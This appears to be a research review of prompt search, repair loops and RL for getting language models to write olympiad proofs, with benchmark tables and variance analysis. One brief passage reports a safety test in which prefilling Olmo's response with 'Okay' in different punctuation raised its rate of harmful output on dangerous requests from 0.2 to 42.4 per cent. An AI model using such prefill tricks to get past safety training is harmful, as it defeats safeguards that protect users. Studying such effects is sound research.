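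Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, compared extra drafts with extra repair more directly. They tested versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 30 hard problems worth 210 points. With their RL-trained version, doubling the first drafts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the score of the top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139. In another run, the same version wrote 128 drafts, repaired the best ones over up to seven more rounds, and scored 180, a gain of 45 points over the 128-draft run. The repair run produced up to eight times as many proofs, or three doublings, so at four points per doubling, new drafts alone would have added only about 12 points. This is a rough estimate because the two set-ups used different prompts and judging rules, but it suggests that feedback on earlier drafts helps much more than extra independent attempts.

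### Would the loop work on a base model?

Huang and Yang use "base models" to mean the models their pipeline runs on, which are Gemini, Grok-4 and GPT-5. All three had already been trained with RL. The result is strong evidence that a good scaffold can bring out ability that an RL-trained model doesn't show in a single response, but it doesn't establish whether a scaffold could replace the RL.

No one appears to have published a run of the pipeline on a model without RL. Li and colleagues used their loop on the final, RL-trained version of SU-01, not on its earlier stages. If researchers published the drafts and bug reports, even a failed run on a base model would show whether the model lacked ideas or couldn't recognise its own errors.

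The checking may be unreliable. Huang and Yang did not measure how often their verifier missed critical errors, but in their experience it seldom did, and running it a few more times would very likely catch any it missed. Moshkov and colleagues tested repeated checking on 300 proofs, comparing the results against a jury of three other companies' models. A proof passed only if every judgement gave it full marks.

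| Who judged | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 judgements | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL-trained specialist, 8 judgements | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Supervised specialist, 8 judgements | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, 16 judgements | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The general release of Nemotron accepted nearly a third of the wrong proofs on all eight readings. If its judgements were independent, it would have to miss the fault in a typical wrong proof about 87 per cent of the time to do this. It more likely overlooks the same faults on every reading, which more readings can't fix. Further training on proofs made the model much stricter. The 300 proofs were unusually hard to judge, so error rates on ordinary drafts may be lower. But a base model with a verifier prompt could easily make more mistakes than the general release, which had its developers' full training.

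A strict checker also rejects most correct proofs. This matters little when the generator can produce more of them, as Nemotron could. But if a base model proves a problem only once in a thousand tries, a checker that rejects four out of five correct proofs would make the search take five times as long.

Staying coherent over long texts may be another obstacle. Counting the reasoning, SU-01's first drafts on the 2026 USAMO had a median length of 106,000 tokens, and its repairs had a median of 83,000. Li and colleagues argue that extra computing helps only if a model stays coherent through repeated drafts and criticisms. They trained SU-01 to do this using reinforcement learning on responses of up to 160,000 tokens, and some of the prompts contained a failed proof to repair.

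### What each stage of training added

Unlike OpenAI and DeepMind, the two open projects also published scores for different stages of training. Li and colleagues started with P1-30B-A3B, a reasoning model already trained with RL on physics problems. They gave it supervised training on 338,000 written examples and then ran two stages of RL. The first stage rewarded correct final answers. In the second, another model scored each complete proof 1 or 0.

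All scores below are percentages. IMO-ProofBench is a companion to IMO-AnswerBench that marks whole proofs.

| After this stage | IMO-AnswerBench | IMO-ProofBench, basic | IMO-ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Supervised training | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| RL on final answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| RL on whole proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| Adding the loop | not reported | 91.0 | 49.5 |

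The starting model correctly answered more than two-thirds of the short-answer problems but scored only 6 per cent on the harder proofs. High short-answer scores, like those of the newest base models, are therefore weak evidence that a model can write proofs.

Supervised training made the model worse at finding answers and much better at writing proofs. Averaged over the two halves of ProofBench, supervised training raised the score from 20 to 36 per cent, RL raised it to 58 and the loop raised it to 70. The gains were about 16 points from supervised training, 21 from RL and 13 from the loop. A different order might have split the gain differently, since each stage built on what the previous one had taught. RL that rewarded only final answers still raised the two proof scores by 19 and 10 points.

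The RL run was short compared with DeepSeek-R1's, at 200 steps and roughly 205,000 responses, but the responses were often very long. With the loop, the finished model scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO and 35 on the 2026 USAMO, where the gold line was 25. Both exams were public before the work appeared in May 2026. Li and colleagues filtered known test problems out of their training data.

Moshkov and colleagues officially entered their system in the 2026 IMO, where it scored 30 points, one above that year's gold cutoff. It solved four problems completely and got one point on each of the other two. They started from the general release of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-weight model that NVIDIA had already trained with RL. They made two specialists from it separately, one by supervised training on proofs and one by more RL on proofs.

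For comparison, each of the three versions ran alone in a generate, verify and repair loop on the 30-problem set. The jury scored each version out of 210.

| | General release | Supervised specialist | RL specialist | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs after round 1 | 34 | 70 | 47 | 91 |
| Accepted proofs after round 8 | 145 | 147 | 152 | 167 |
| Final score, with the best available proof where none was accepted | 162 | 165 | 180 | 188 |

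In the first round, the supervised specialist scored twice as high as the general release. After eight rounds, its lead over the general release had shrunk to three points, while the RL specialist's was 18. For a model at this level, the loop could therefore make up for most of what the extra supervised training had added, but less of what the extra RL had. The general release might do slightly better on a neutral set of problems, because Moshkov and colleagues chose these partly by how it had done in a trial run and included ten it had failed to solve.

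These results support the view that scaffolds and training partly substitute for each other. But the general release had already received much more training than a base model, and the loop used a lot of computation. At the IMO, the system began each problem with 384 drafts, 16 from each combination of three model versions and eight prompts. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as proving lemmas first, comparing routes or looking for counterexamples. Across the six problems, the system generated 707 million tokens before it had all the proofs it would submit, and 2.31 billion by the time it stopped. The main experiments varied the models and the number of drafts rather than the prompts, so the contribution of the eight strategies is unknown.

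### Where the supervised examples came from

Neither project tested whether supervised training can reach gold without RL, since both started from models already trained with RL and neither reported an IMO score for its supervised stage. Li and colleagues say they found it more efficient to teach proof-writing to a post-trained model than to a base model, but they give no figures.

The training examples also came from models trained with RL. Li and colleagues generated theirs with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an RL-trained model that had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. On ProofBench, SU-01 scored 36 per cent after the supervised stage and 57.6 per cent after its own RL, slightly above Speciale's 56 per cent. Moshkov and colleagues used a later DeepSeek model to write 414,890 examples, about 70 per cent of which were assessments of proofs or assessments of those assessments.

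Supervised training on such text can copy, with little compute, habits that RL has already strengthened in another model. The student needs no rewards of its own because the teacher's training has largely determined what a good proof attempt looks like, including when to check a step and when to give up on an approach. A base model that reached gold after training on these examples would therefore be free of RL only in the narrow sense that it had not been trained with RL itself.

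### Putting the rewards into the prompt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tried to move RL's trial and error into the prompt. In their method, in-context reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and receives a numerical reward. The next prompt contains the problem, all earlier attempts and their rewards, and an instruction either to try something completely different or to write a response that would score higher. The program repeats this many times without changing the model's weights.

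This clearly did more than sampling on one task, the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 scored its own steps and solved 90 per cent of the puzzles within 50 attempts. Independent sampling reached 49 per cent, even with a perfect judge picking the best answer. Performance fell when Song and colleagues replaced all the rewards with zeros, so the reward values themselves helped the model.

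They then tried four set-ups on AIME and HMMT problems. Self-Refine, used here for comparison, has the model criticise its own answer in words and rewrite it. The scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME: plain | AIME: Self-Refine | AIME: in-context RL | HMMT: plain | HMMT: Self-Refine | HMMT: in-context RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 22.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
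| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 66.6 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.6 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Phi-4 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

None of these is a base model. Phi-4 is the closest to a model without RL, because Microsoft tuned it on written examples and on pairs of better and worse answers. Both loop methods helped it, so a model doesn't need RL on reasoning to benefit from a loop. But it still solved only about one HMMT problem in eight. Each exam also seems to have only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

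The two Qwen rows use the same weights. Turning on the reasoning mode that Qwen's developers had trained into the model raised the AIME score by 44 points with a single response, while dozens of attempts with rewards raised it by 24.

The rewards in the mathematics tests are also a problem because they may have revealed which of the model's earlier answers were right, information that contestants don't get during an exam. The rewards came from a separate reward model, and Song and colleagues' description suggests that it compared each response with the correct answer. If so, a model could score at least as well as its pass@k just by keeping a rewarded answer and abandoning the others. The results should therefore be compared with the plain model's pass@k for the same number of attempts, which Song and colleagues don't report for mathematics.

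For olympiad proofs, the reward would have to come from a judge of whole arguments, which would make the errors that Moshkov and colleagues measured. The context window is also a limit. Song and colleagues shortened earlier answers so that at least 32 would fit in the prompt, which leaves at most 1,000 tokens for each in a 32,000-token window. A finished proof might just fit, but the working behind it would not.

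## Why is a good prompt so hard to find?

Wang and colleagues found their two-token cues by testing a short list of likely openings. A prompt that gets a model to write olympiad proofs may be longer and less obvious, and nobody has a short list of candidates to test.

Finding it is an optimisation problem. Let R(x, y) be the mark for response y to problem x, say 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. The score of a prompt p is

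S(p) = the average of R(x, y) over problems x, and over the responses y that the model writes when given p and x.

The aim is to find the prompt p of at most L tokens with the highest S(p), while the model's weights stay fixed. No formula gives S(p), so estimating it for even one prompt requires running the model on a sample of problems and marking its solutions.

### How much does the size of the space matter?

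If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^L strings of L tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a length of 20 tokens, that is (10⁵)²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰. A computer testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶.

How hard a good prompt is to find depends mainly on how common good prompts are and whether a failed attempt gives any clue about where to look next, rather than on the number of possible strings. If one string in a thousand worked, anyone could find one in a few thousand random tries, however large the space. Similarly, training finds good settings for a model with 7.6 billion two-byte weights, even though the number of possible settings is about 37 billion digits long.

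Most strings are useless as prompts, and many of the rest work about equally well. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts*, measured this on a small model, Flan-T5, using the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They put each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in front of 16 labelled examples and recorded how the probability of the right label changed. About 1 per cent of tokens had most of the influence, while most tokens did nothing or did harm. For a five-token prompt, keeping only the best 1 per cent of tokens makes the search space 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, times smaller. They then drew 100 random prompts from this smaller space, and the median one did about as well as the prompt found by RLPrompt, a search method that needs much more computation.

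This worked because every token on its own produced a measurable change in the score. Tokens that start a long piece of reasoning are harder to combine. Olmo scored 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 when Wang and colleagues started its response with just a full stop and a blank line. Adding one random token after that lowered the score to between 33 and 47 per cent.

### Why small improvements are hard to find

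Training a model's weights works because changing a weight slightly changes the output slightly, and the gradient gives the direction of the change to make. A prompt can't be adjusted this way because it is made of tokens, and no token lies halfway between "prove" and "show". The model does represent each token as a vector, and a program can calculate which way that vector should move. But the nearest real token in that direction may be far away, and vectors that match no token have little meaning in the model, as Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) note in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*.

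Sampling also makes good prompts hard to find. A model makes thousands of random draws to write its response to an olympiad problem, and the response is marked only at the end. Ordinary gradient calculations can't pass through these draws to connect the mark to the prompt. They can be used to make one fixed text, such as a known proof, more likely, but this requires already having the proof, and it favours that wording over other correct ones.

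Small edits can also have large effects, so one prompt's score is a poor guide to the scores of similar prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, ran a prompt optimizer in reverse to look for harmful additions. Inserting trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into a plain instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's score on the 2025 AIME from 76 to 10 per cent. The model's mathematics may not have suffered, because most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

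Punctuation can matter as much. In a safety test, Wang and colleagues gave Olmo dangerous requests and started its responses with "Okay". Olmo produced harmful text in 0.2 per cent of cases when the word came with a full stop and a blank line, and in 42.4 per cent with different spacing and punctuation.

### Following the gradient anyway

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, found a way to use gradients on real tokens. Their method, PEZ, keeps a list of vectors that can take any values, and repeats three steps:

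1. Replace each free vector with the vector of the nearest real token.
2. Run the model on this real prompt and calculate the gradient of the error.
3. Apply the gradient to the free vectors and leave the real tokens alone.

One step may not change any token, but the steps add up until a free vector is closer to a different token. At the end, the nearest real tokens become the prompt. A related method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist single-token swaps. It then tests a random batch of them on the model and keeps the best.

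Both methods can find strings that no person would think of writing, but they need access to the model's weights and a differentiable error. Wen and colleagues had such an error because they worked on image prompts and text classification. Even with images, 16 tokens worked best, and longer prompts lowered the error further without producing better images.

For olympiad proofs, a searcher could use the probability a model assigns to known proofs as a stand-in for the mark, but experience with images suggests caution. Williams and colleagues used PEZ, GCG and two other search methods to recover the prompts behind AI-generated images, guided by an automatic measure of how well a text matches a picture. The methods did well on that measure, but prompts from an ordinary captioning program often produced images closer to the originals.

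### Rewriting, beam search and evolution

A language model can also propose new prompts. This needs no access to the weights, and nearly all its proposals are sensible text. The simplest method is to ask a model once to improve the prompt, but this rarely helped in the tests Taneja (2025) reports in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*.

Beam search did better. GPT-4o rewrote the starting prompt in four ways: shorter, more detailed, reordered, and with examples added. A program scored each version on five test questions, and GPT-4o then rewrote the best two in the same four ways. On a reasoning task, the score rose from two to four out of five on the test questions, and from two to five out of ten on new questions. These tests are far too small to measure the gain, but they illustrate how part of the improvement commonly disappears on new questions.

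Beam search reaches only those prompts whose earlier versions also scored well. If an improvement takes two changes and either one alone lowers the score, the search will probably discard the prompt after the first change.

Evolutionary search keeps a larger and more varied set of prompts. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the best tenth of the prompts survive each round. Half of the next generation comes from exchanging tokens between two survivors, and the other half from replacing tokens in a single survivor.

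Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, show why variety helps. They used a program to delete tokens from prompts made of worked examples. When the program kept every deletion that raised the score, different orders of deletion led to different final prompts, with quite different scores. Each run had stopped at a local optimum, a prompt that no single deletion improves even though better prompts exist. Evolutionary search found good prompts more often than random search did, and its advantage grew as the starting text got longer. These were language tasks, such as telling subjective sentences from objective ones, on which almost any prompt scores something. Evolutionary search can't make progress when every prompt scores zero, because it selects prompts by their differences in score.

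### Learning from failures: GEPA

GEPA, the optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues developed, combines evolution with rewriting. It also gives the rewriting model an account of what went wrong. In outline, it works like this:

1. Score the starting prompt on each problem in a validation set.
2. For every validation problem, find the prompts that do best on it. Drop any prompt that another one matches or beats throughout, and pick one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on many problems.
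3. Run the chosen prompt on a small batch of training problems, and collect the model's working, the marks and any written feedback, such as an error message.
4. Have a language model read all this and write a revised prompt.
5. If the revision does better on the same batch, score it on the validation set and add it to the pool.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation average.

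The unusual choice in step 2 is to keep a prompt that does poorly on average but solves a problem no other prompt solves, because the prompt may contain a useful idea. Across four tasks, GEPA gained 12.4 points with this rule, compared with 6.1 points when it always revised the best prompt so far and 5.1 points with a beam of four prompts.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA mainly with reinforcement learning (RL). They ran both on Qwen3-8B and gave RL 24,000 attempts per task. The table also includes MIPROv2, an older optimizer that searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. Scores are percentages.

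| Task | Start | RL | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
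| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning (RL) on five of the six tasks with far fewer attempts, and used most of them for validation. On the sixth, the AIME, RL gained 10.7 points and GEPA gained 4.7, while MIPROv2 lowered the score.

A plausible explanation is that prompts are good at explaining a task. In the HotpotQA system, the starting prompt for the second search named only the input and output fields. GEPA's final prompt told the model to look for documents the first search had missed and explained how to guess what they were about. A paragraph can convey this directly, whereas with RL the model has to learn it from scores alone. An AIME problem needs no such explanation. However, one model and one exam can't establish a rule, and GEPA and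 RL scored nearly the same on LiveBench-Math.

The RL runs were also small. DeepSeek-R1's RL run used about 200 times as many attempts. In the main comparison, RL trained only a small adapter, though training all the weights gave a similar result. Qwen3-8B was also not a base model. GEPA's average lead is therefore good evidence that prompts can be an efficient way to adapt a trained model to a task, but it is little evidence about whether prompts could replace the RL behind the gold medals.

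Later tests suggest that the gains depend on how much the starting prompt leaves out. According to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), two reasoning models already performed competitively on HotpotQA with a minimal instruction. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six optimizers, including GEPA, on eight models, starting from a prompt that only asked for the best move. Some optimized prompts raised the score, some made no difference and some lowered it.

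Few studies in this literature test hard mathematics. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses optimization logs from 11 benchmarks, but the models already averaged 97 per cent at the start on the two that involve mathematics.

### Training a model to write prompts

Reinforcement learning can also train a second model to write prompts for the target model. The second model proposes a prompt, the target attempts some problems with it, and the target's average score becomes the second model's reward. Training changes only the second model's weights. If the result is one fixed prompt, using it still counts as prompting in the strict sense, even though RL found it.

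Such a writer needs no gradient through the target model, and in principle it can learn to propose any text. But it learns only if its prompts receive different scores. In *p1* (2026), training the writer on a full set of varied reasoning problems barely changed the target model's scores, and GEPA barely changed them either. Training the writer on a small, selected subset clearly raised the scores, and the gains carried over to other reasoning benchmarks.

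### Do good prompts work on other models?

The evidence on whether prompts transfer between models is mixed. If they transferred well, a searcher could find a prompt on a cheap model and use it on an expensive one, or start from prompts that had worked elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts on Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent, about three-quarters of the gain from optimizing on that model directly. The share was smaller on mathematics, at about a third on the AIME and a fifth on LiveBench-Math.

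*Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) optimized prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 with a variant of GEPA. One of its two tasks was writing algebra proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The table compares the optimized prompt with the search's starting prompt and a careful handwritten one.

| Model | Starting prompt | Handwritten prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
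| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.7% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 47.2% | 61.1% |
| GLM 5 | 91.7% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that good prompts rely on habits specific to one model. They may be right, but the percentages are all consistent with a test of 36 problems, so on three of the four models the scores for the optimized and handwritten prompts differ by only one problem. The content of the prompts is more informative than the scores. During the search, the prompts roughly doubled in length and came to include methods such as Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial factorises, so part of what the search found was mathematics that the rewriting model had added.

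Cues for base models can also be expected to transfer poorly because their effect depends on how they were used in the training text, which differs between models. Some variants of "Alright", the word in Qwen's cue, scored slightly higher on Olmo than Olmo's own cue did, but no opening that Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B much.

### Why sampling cues from the model is no shortcut

A base model writes its own openings, so one might let it generate many and keep those that lead to correct solutions. Simple arithmetic limits how far this can go. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a response to problem x is a correct solution, and P(y | x, c) the same probability when someone supplies the cue c as the start of the response. One way for the model to solve the problem is to write c by chance and then continue correctly. Since there may be other ways too,

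P(y | x) ≥ P(c | x) · P(y | x, c).

Dividing both sides by the last factor gives a ceiling on the probability of the cue:

P(c | x) ≤ P(y | x) / P(y | x, c).

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million tries, and certain cues would raise its chance to one half. The probability that the model begins with any of these cues is at most 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million, because otherwise it would solve the problem more than once in a million tries. Someone sampling openings from the model would therefore need at least 500,000 of them, on average, to find one such cue, and would still have to recognise it. Sampling full solutions would produce a correct one about once in a million tries, so searching for a cue reduces the number of samples by at most a factor of two.

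A cue can multiply the success rate by at most 1/P(c | x). Olmo's cue had a probability of 0.14 before RL, so on a problem where that figure holds, it could raise the success rate at most sevenfold. The least likely of the 20 candidate openings averaged 0.7 per cent, which allows a factor of about 140. Raising a success rate from one in a thousand to 80 per cent takes a factor of 800. A search limited to openings the model is likely to write will therefore miss any cue that powerful, unless the cue is much more likely on other problems, where the search might find it.

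This limit applies only to text at the start of the response. An instruction placed before the problem changes x, and the inequality doesn't connect the success rates for different values of x. The limit also doesn't stop people or other models from proposing a cue that the base model would almost never write. "Okay" without the full stop and blank line ranked 542nd among Olmo's possible first tokens, yet Olmo scored 74.9 per cent on MATH-500 when its responses began with it. After Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the mid-training text, the model's probability of writing "Okay" after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about one in two million, but the cue still worked when they supplied it. A person who had seen a few reasoning traces might have tried it straight away.

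### Do good prompts look like sensible language?

Effective prompts often don't read like ordinary language, at least when a program is free to choose any tokens. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that machine-optimized prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns, and that these tokens are relatively rare in the training data. Such prompts also produce internal activations that are clearly different from those produced by ordinary language. Yet models can use text that looks like noise to people. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), models fine-tuned on garbled versions of instruction data did about as well as models fine-tuned on the originals.

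Counting explains part of this. Suppose a reader would accept 100 of the 100,000 possible tokens at each position as sensible. Then 10⁴⁰ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token strings are readable, or one in 10⁶⁰. Unless readable strings are much better than the rest, the best string is almost certainly gibberish.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, make a similar point in terms of probability. A search that maximises only P(answer | prompt) has no reason to prefer normal language. They added the missing preference by looking for prompts with a high value of

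log P(answer | prompt) + log P(prompt),

where the second term is high for text that the model finds natural. They tested this on 371 factual questions with a small Llama model, using the known answer to search for a prompt. Without the second term, GCG found strings that often made the answer far more probable than the real question did, but that read as nonsense. Sampling with both terms gave much more fluent prompts that made the answer slightly less probable than the real question did.

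A search limited to readable text can therefore miss better prompts, including some that are only a few deletions away from normal English. Wang, Hu and Bing took a popular instruction that scored 81.5 per cent on a set of arithmetic word problems and deleted five words. The shortened version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", scored 86.7 per cent.

The more serious omission may be readable text that makes no sense as advice. A language model asked for a better mathematics prompt will suggest checking each step or stating assumptions. It is unlikely to suggest a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", which helped Olmo more than instructions written by an automatic optimizer.

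It is unclear how much the results on gibberish prompts matter for proofs. The strongest come from tasks where the target is a label or a short known answer, and a string that makes a model produce one particular answer need not make it reason better in general. If a prompt works mainly as evidence of who is writing, the best olympiad prompt may look like the first page of a very good solution. It would then make sense to search readable text, although the page might have to be in an unexpected style.

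### What complexity theory adds

To prove that finding prompts is hard in the worst case, Yu and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one has to set true-or-false variables so that many short conditions all hold. They turn any such puzzle into a transformer and a task for which a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly found prompts for every transformer would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which nobody knows how to do. The result also holds for a model that always picks its most likely next token, so the difficulty does not depend on randomness in the output.

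Searching for a response can also be hard, even when the prompt is fixed. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) proves that finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, even for a simple type of model whose responses are easy to sample and score.

The worst case may not arise with a trained model, and a short search was enough for easy contest problems. The problem Yu and colleagues study is also easier in one respect than finding an olympiad prompt, because their searcher has the target answers and can calculate exactly how probable a prompt makes them. Someone looking for an olympiad prompt has to judge it by the proofs the model happens to write.

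## Why does hard mathematics give a prompt search so little to go on?

If one prompt scores 50 per cent in a test and another scores 45, the first may be better, or it may have drawn luckier responses from the model. Every search method uses scores like these to choose between prompts, so it makes progress only if the real differences are large enough to detect despite the luck. In *p1*, Gao and colleagues measured both effects and found that on contest mathematics, luck accounts for more of the variation in scores than real differences between prompts do.

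### Luck and quality in a prompt's score

Suppose we test N system prompts (texts placed before every problem) on a single problem, sampling M independent responses with each. Let pₙ be the probability that a response to prompt n is correct, and r̂ₙ the fraction of its M responses that are correct. If a correct response scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, each score has variance pₙ(1 − pₙ), so their average, r̂ₙ, has variance pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M.

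The variance of the N measured scores is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. On average, the square of r̂ₙ is pₙ² + pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M, and the square of the mean score is p̄² + (1/N²) Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M, where p̄ is the average of the pₙ. Subtracting gives

E[Var(r̂)] = ((N − 1)/N²) · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

with both sums running over the N prompts. Gao and colleagues call the first term the variance among responses, which is luck, and the second the variance among system prompts, which is what the searcher wants to detect.

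If eight of 16 prompts solve the problem 40 per cent of the time and the other eight solve it 50 per cent of the time, the second term is 0.0025. With two responses per prompt, the first term is about 0.115, or 46 times as large. With 128 responses per prompt, the first term falls to 0.0018, and the better prompts start to become distinguishable.

Gao and colleagues measured both terms on real tasks by having Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 16 system prompts and then answer each problem 128 times under each one. On training tasks for IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, the prompts' scores differed by more than chance could explain, but on the 2024 AIME the differences between prompts were smaller than the random variation.

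### Why adding problems can weaken the signal

An obvious remedy is to test each prompt on more problems. With K problems, let pₙᵏ be prompt n's chance on problem k, and let pₙ now be its average over all K. The luck term becomes

((N − 1)/N²) · Σₙ (1/K) Σₖ pₙᵏ(1 − pₙᵏ)/(KM),

which shrinks as the total number of responses per prompt, KM, grows. The second term keeps its old form, but it can shrink as well. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 60 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, while prompt B does the reverse. Either problem alone separates the prompts by 40 points, but on the two together both score 40 per cent.

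In general, let V be the variance among prompts on a single problem, averaged over the problems, and let C be the average covariance between two problems, which is positive if the same prompts tend to do well on both. Expanding the square gives

variance among system prompts = V/K + (1 − 1/K) · C.

If the prompts rank in the same order and by the same margins on every problem, C equals V and adding problems doesn't reduce the variance. If the rankings are unrelated, C is zero and the variance falls as 1/K. If prompts that help on one problem tend to hurt on another, C is negative and the variance falls faster than 1/K.

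On the AIME, the variance among prompts fell faster than the variance from luck as K grew with M fixed, so by this formula C was slightly negative. On IFBench the ratio of the two stayed constant, as it would if the ranking of prompts on one task were unrelated to their ranking on another. Gao and colleagues take the constant ratio to mean that a prompt that works on one IFBench task tends to work on others, but then the ratio should have risen. IFBench is probably easier to search mainly because prompts differ so much in how well they do on each task.

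### Two problems beat thirty

Gao and colleagues then used RL to train a model to write system prompts. At each step it proposed 16 prompts, and a frozen copy of the same model attempted the problems with each. The reward was the average score, which stayed flat when they used all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. Each step took about 1,400 seconds and 960 responses, two per problem for each prompt.

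Some of the same problems worked well when the researchers trained on them alone. Of the ten they tried one at a time, the reward rose most on those with the largest variance among prompts. To select small sets of problems, they therefore estimated that variance for every possible set of a given size and kept the set with the highest. For pairs, this means comparing 435 sets. The responses can be reused across sets, but with 16 prompts and 128 responses per prompt on each problem, the researchers must still generate 61,440 responses before training starts.

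The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's single responses that were correct on exams the search did not use. Each search could run for up to three days on four H100 processors.

| How the prompt was found | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT November 2025 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| GEPA, all 30 problems | 46.9 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 27.1 |
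| RL-trained writer, all 30 problems | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| RL-trained writer, four problems | 48.2 | 55.7 | 42.1 | 28.1 |
| RL-trained writer, best pair | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| RL-trained writer, second pair | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| RL-trained writer, one problem | 47.8 | 55.2 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| RL-trained writer, another single problem | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

The best pair added seven points on the 2025 AIME. Each AIME score is based on 64 responses to each of 30 problems, so that gain is much too large to be sampling error. But the gain was only 1.5 points on the February HMMT, the hardest of the four for this model. The second pair, which the same method had ranked highly, added about three points on each AIME. GEPA, the optimizer that rewrites prompts after reading failed attempts, gained nothing even when it trained or validated on the best pair.

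The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved much less. Its best pair raised the 2025 AIME score from 35.6 to 37.0 per cent and the November HMMT score from 25.4 to 27.1, but the February HMMT score fell slightly. Training on one problem raised the reward on that problem by 25 to 29 points but lowered the score on nearly every exam.

The best prompt contains no mathematics. It asks for the problem, then a section called "Thoughts", then a boxed answer. The thoughts must be plain text without headings or lists, and must include dead ends, doubts and backtracking. Much of the prompt repeats these instructions, and some of it makes little sense, such as repeated instructions to wait for a problem. The prompt from the second pair asks the model to reason like "a confused, slow, and imperfect human". The prompts from the full set of problems had no effect, though they read more like what a person might write,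 with demands for rigour, elegance and advanced techniques.

This fits the earlier finding that "Okay" helps a base model by selecting a way of working. However, Qwen3-4B-Instruct isn't a base model, since its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions. People also pointed the search in the right direction by telling the prompt writer that the model should "think and reason like a human".

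### How many responses does a comparison take?

A standard formula gives the number of responses needed to tell two prompts apart. For a test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and detects a real difference 80 per cent of the time, each prompt needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting the difference between p₁ = 0.47 and p₂ = 0.54 takes about 800 responses per prompt. The GEPA run on the AIME that Agrawal and colleagues reported used 1,839 attempts in total, about enough for one such comparison. Detecting a difference of one percentage point around 50 per cent would take about 39,000 responses per prompt.

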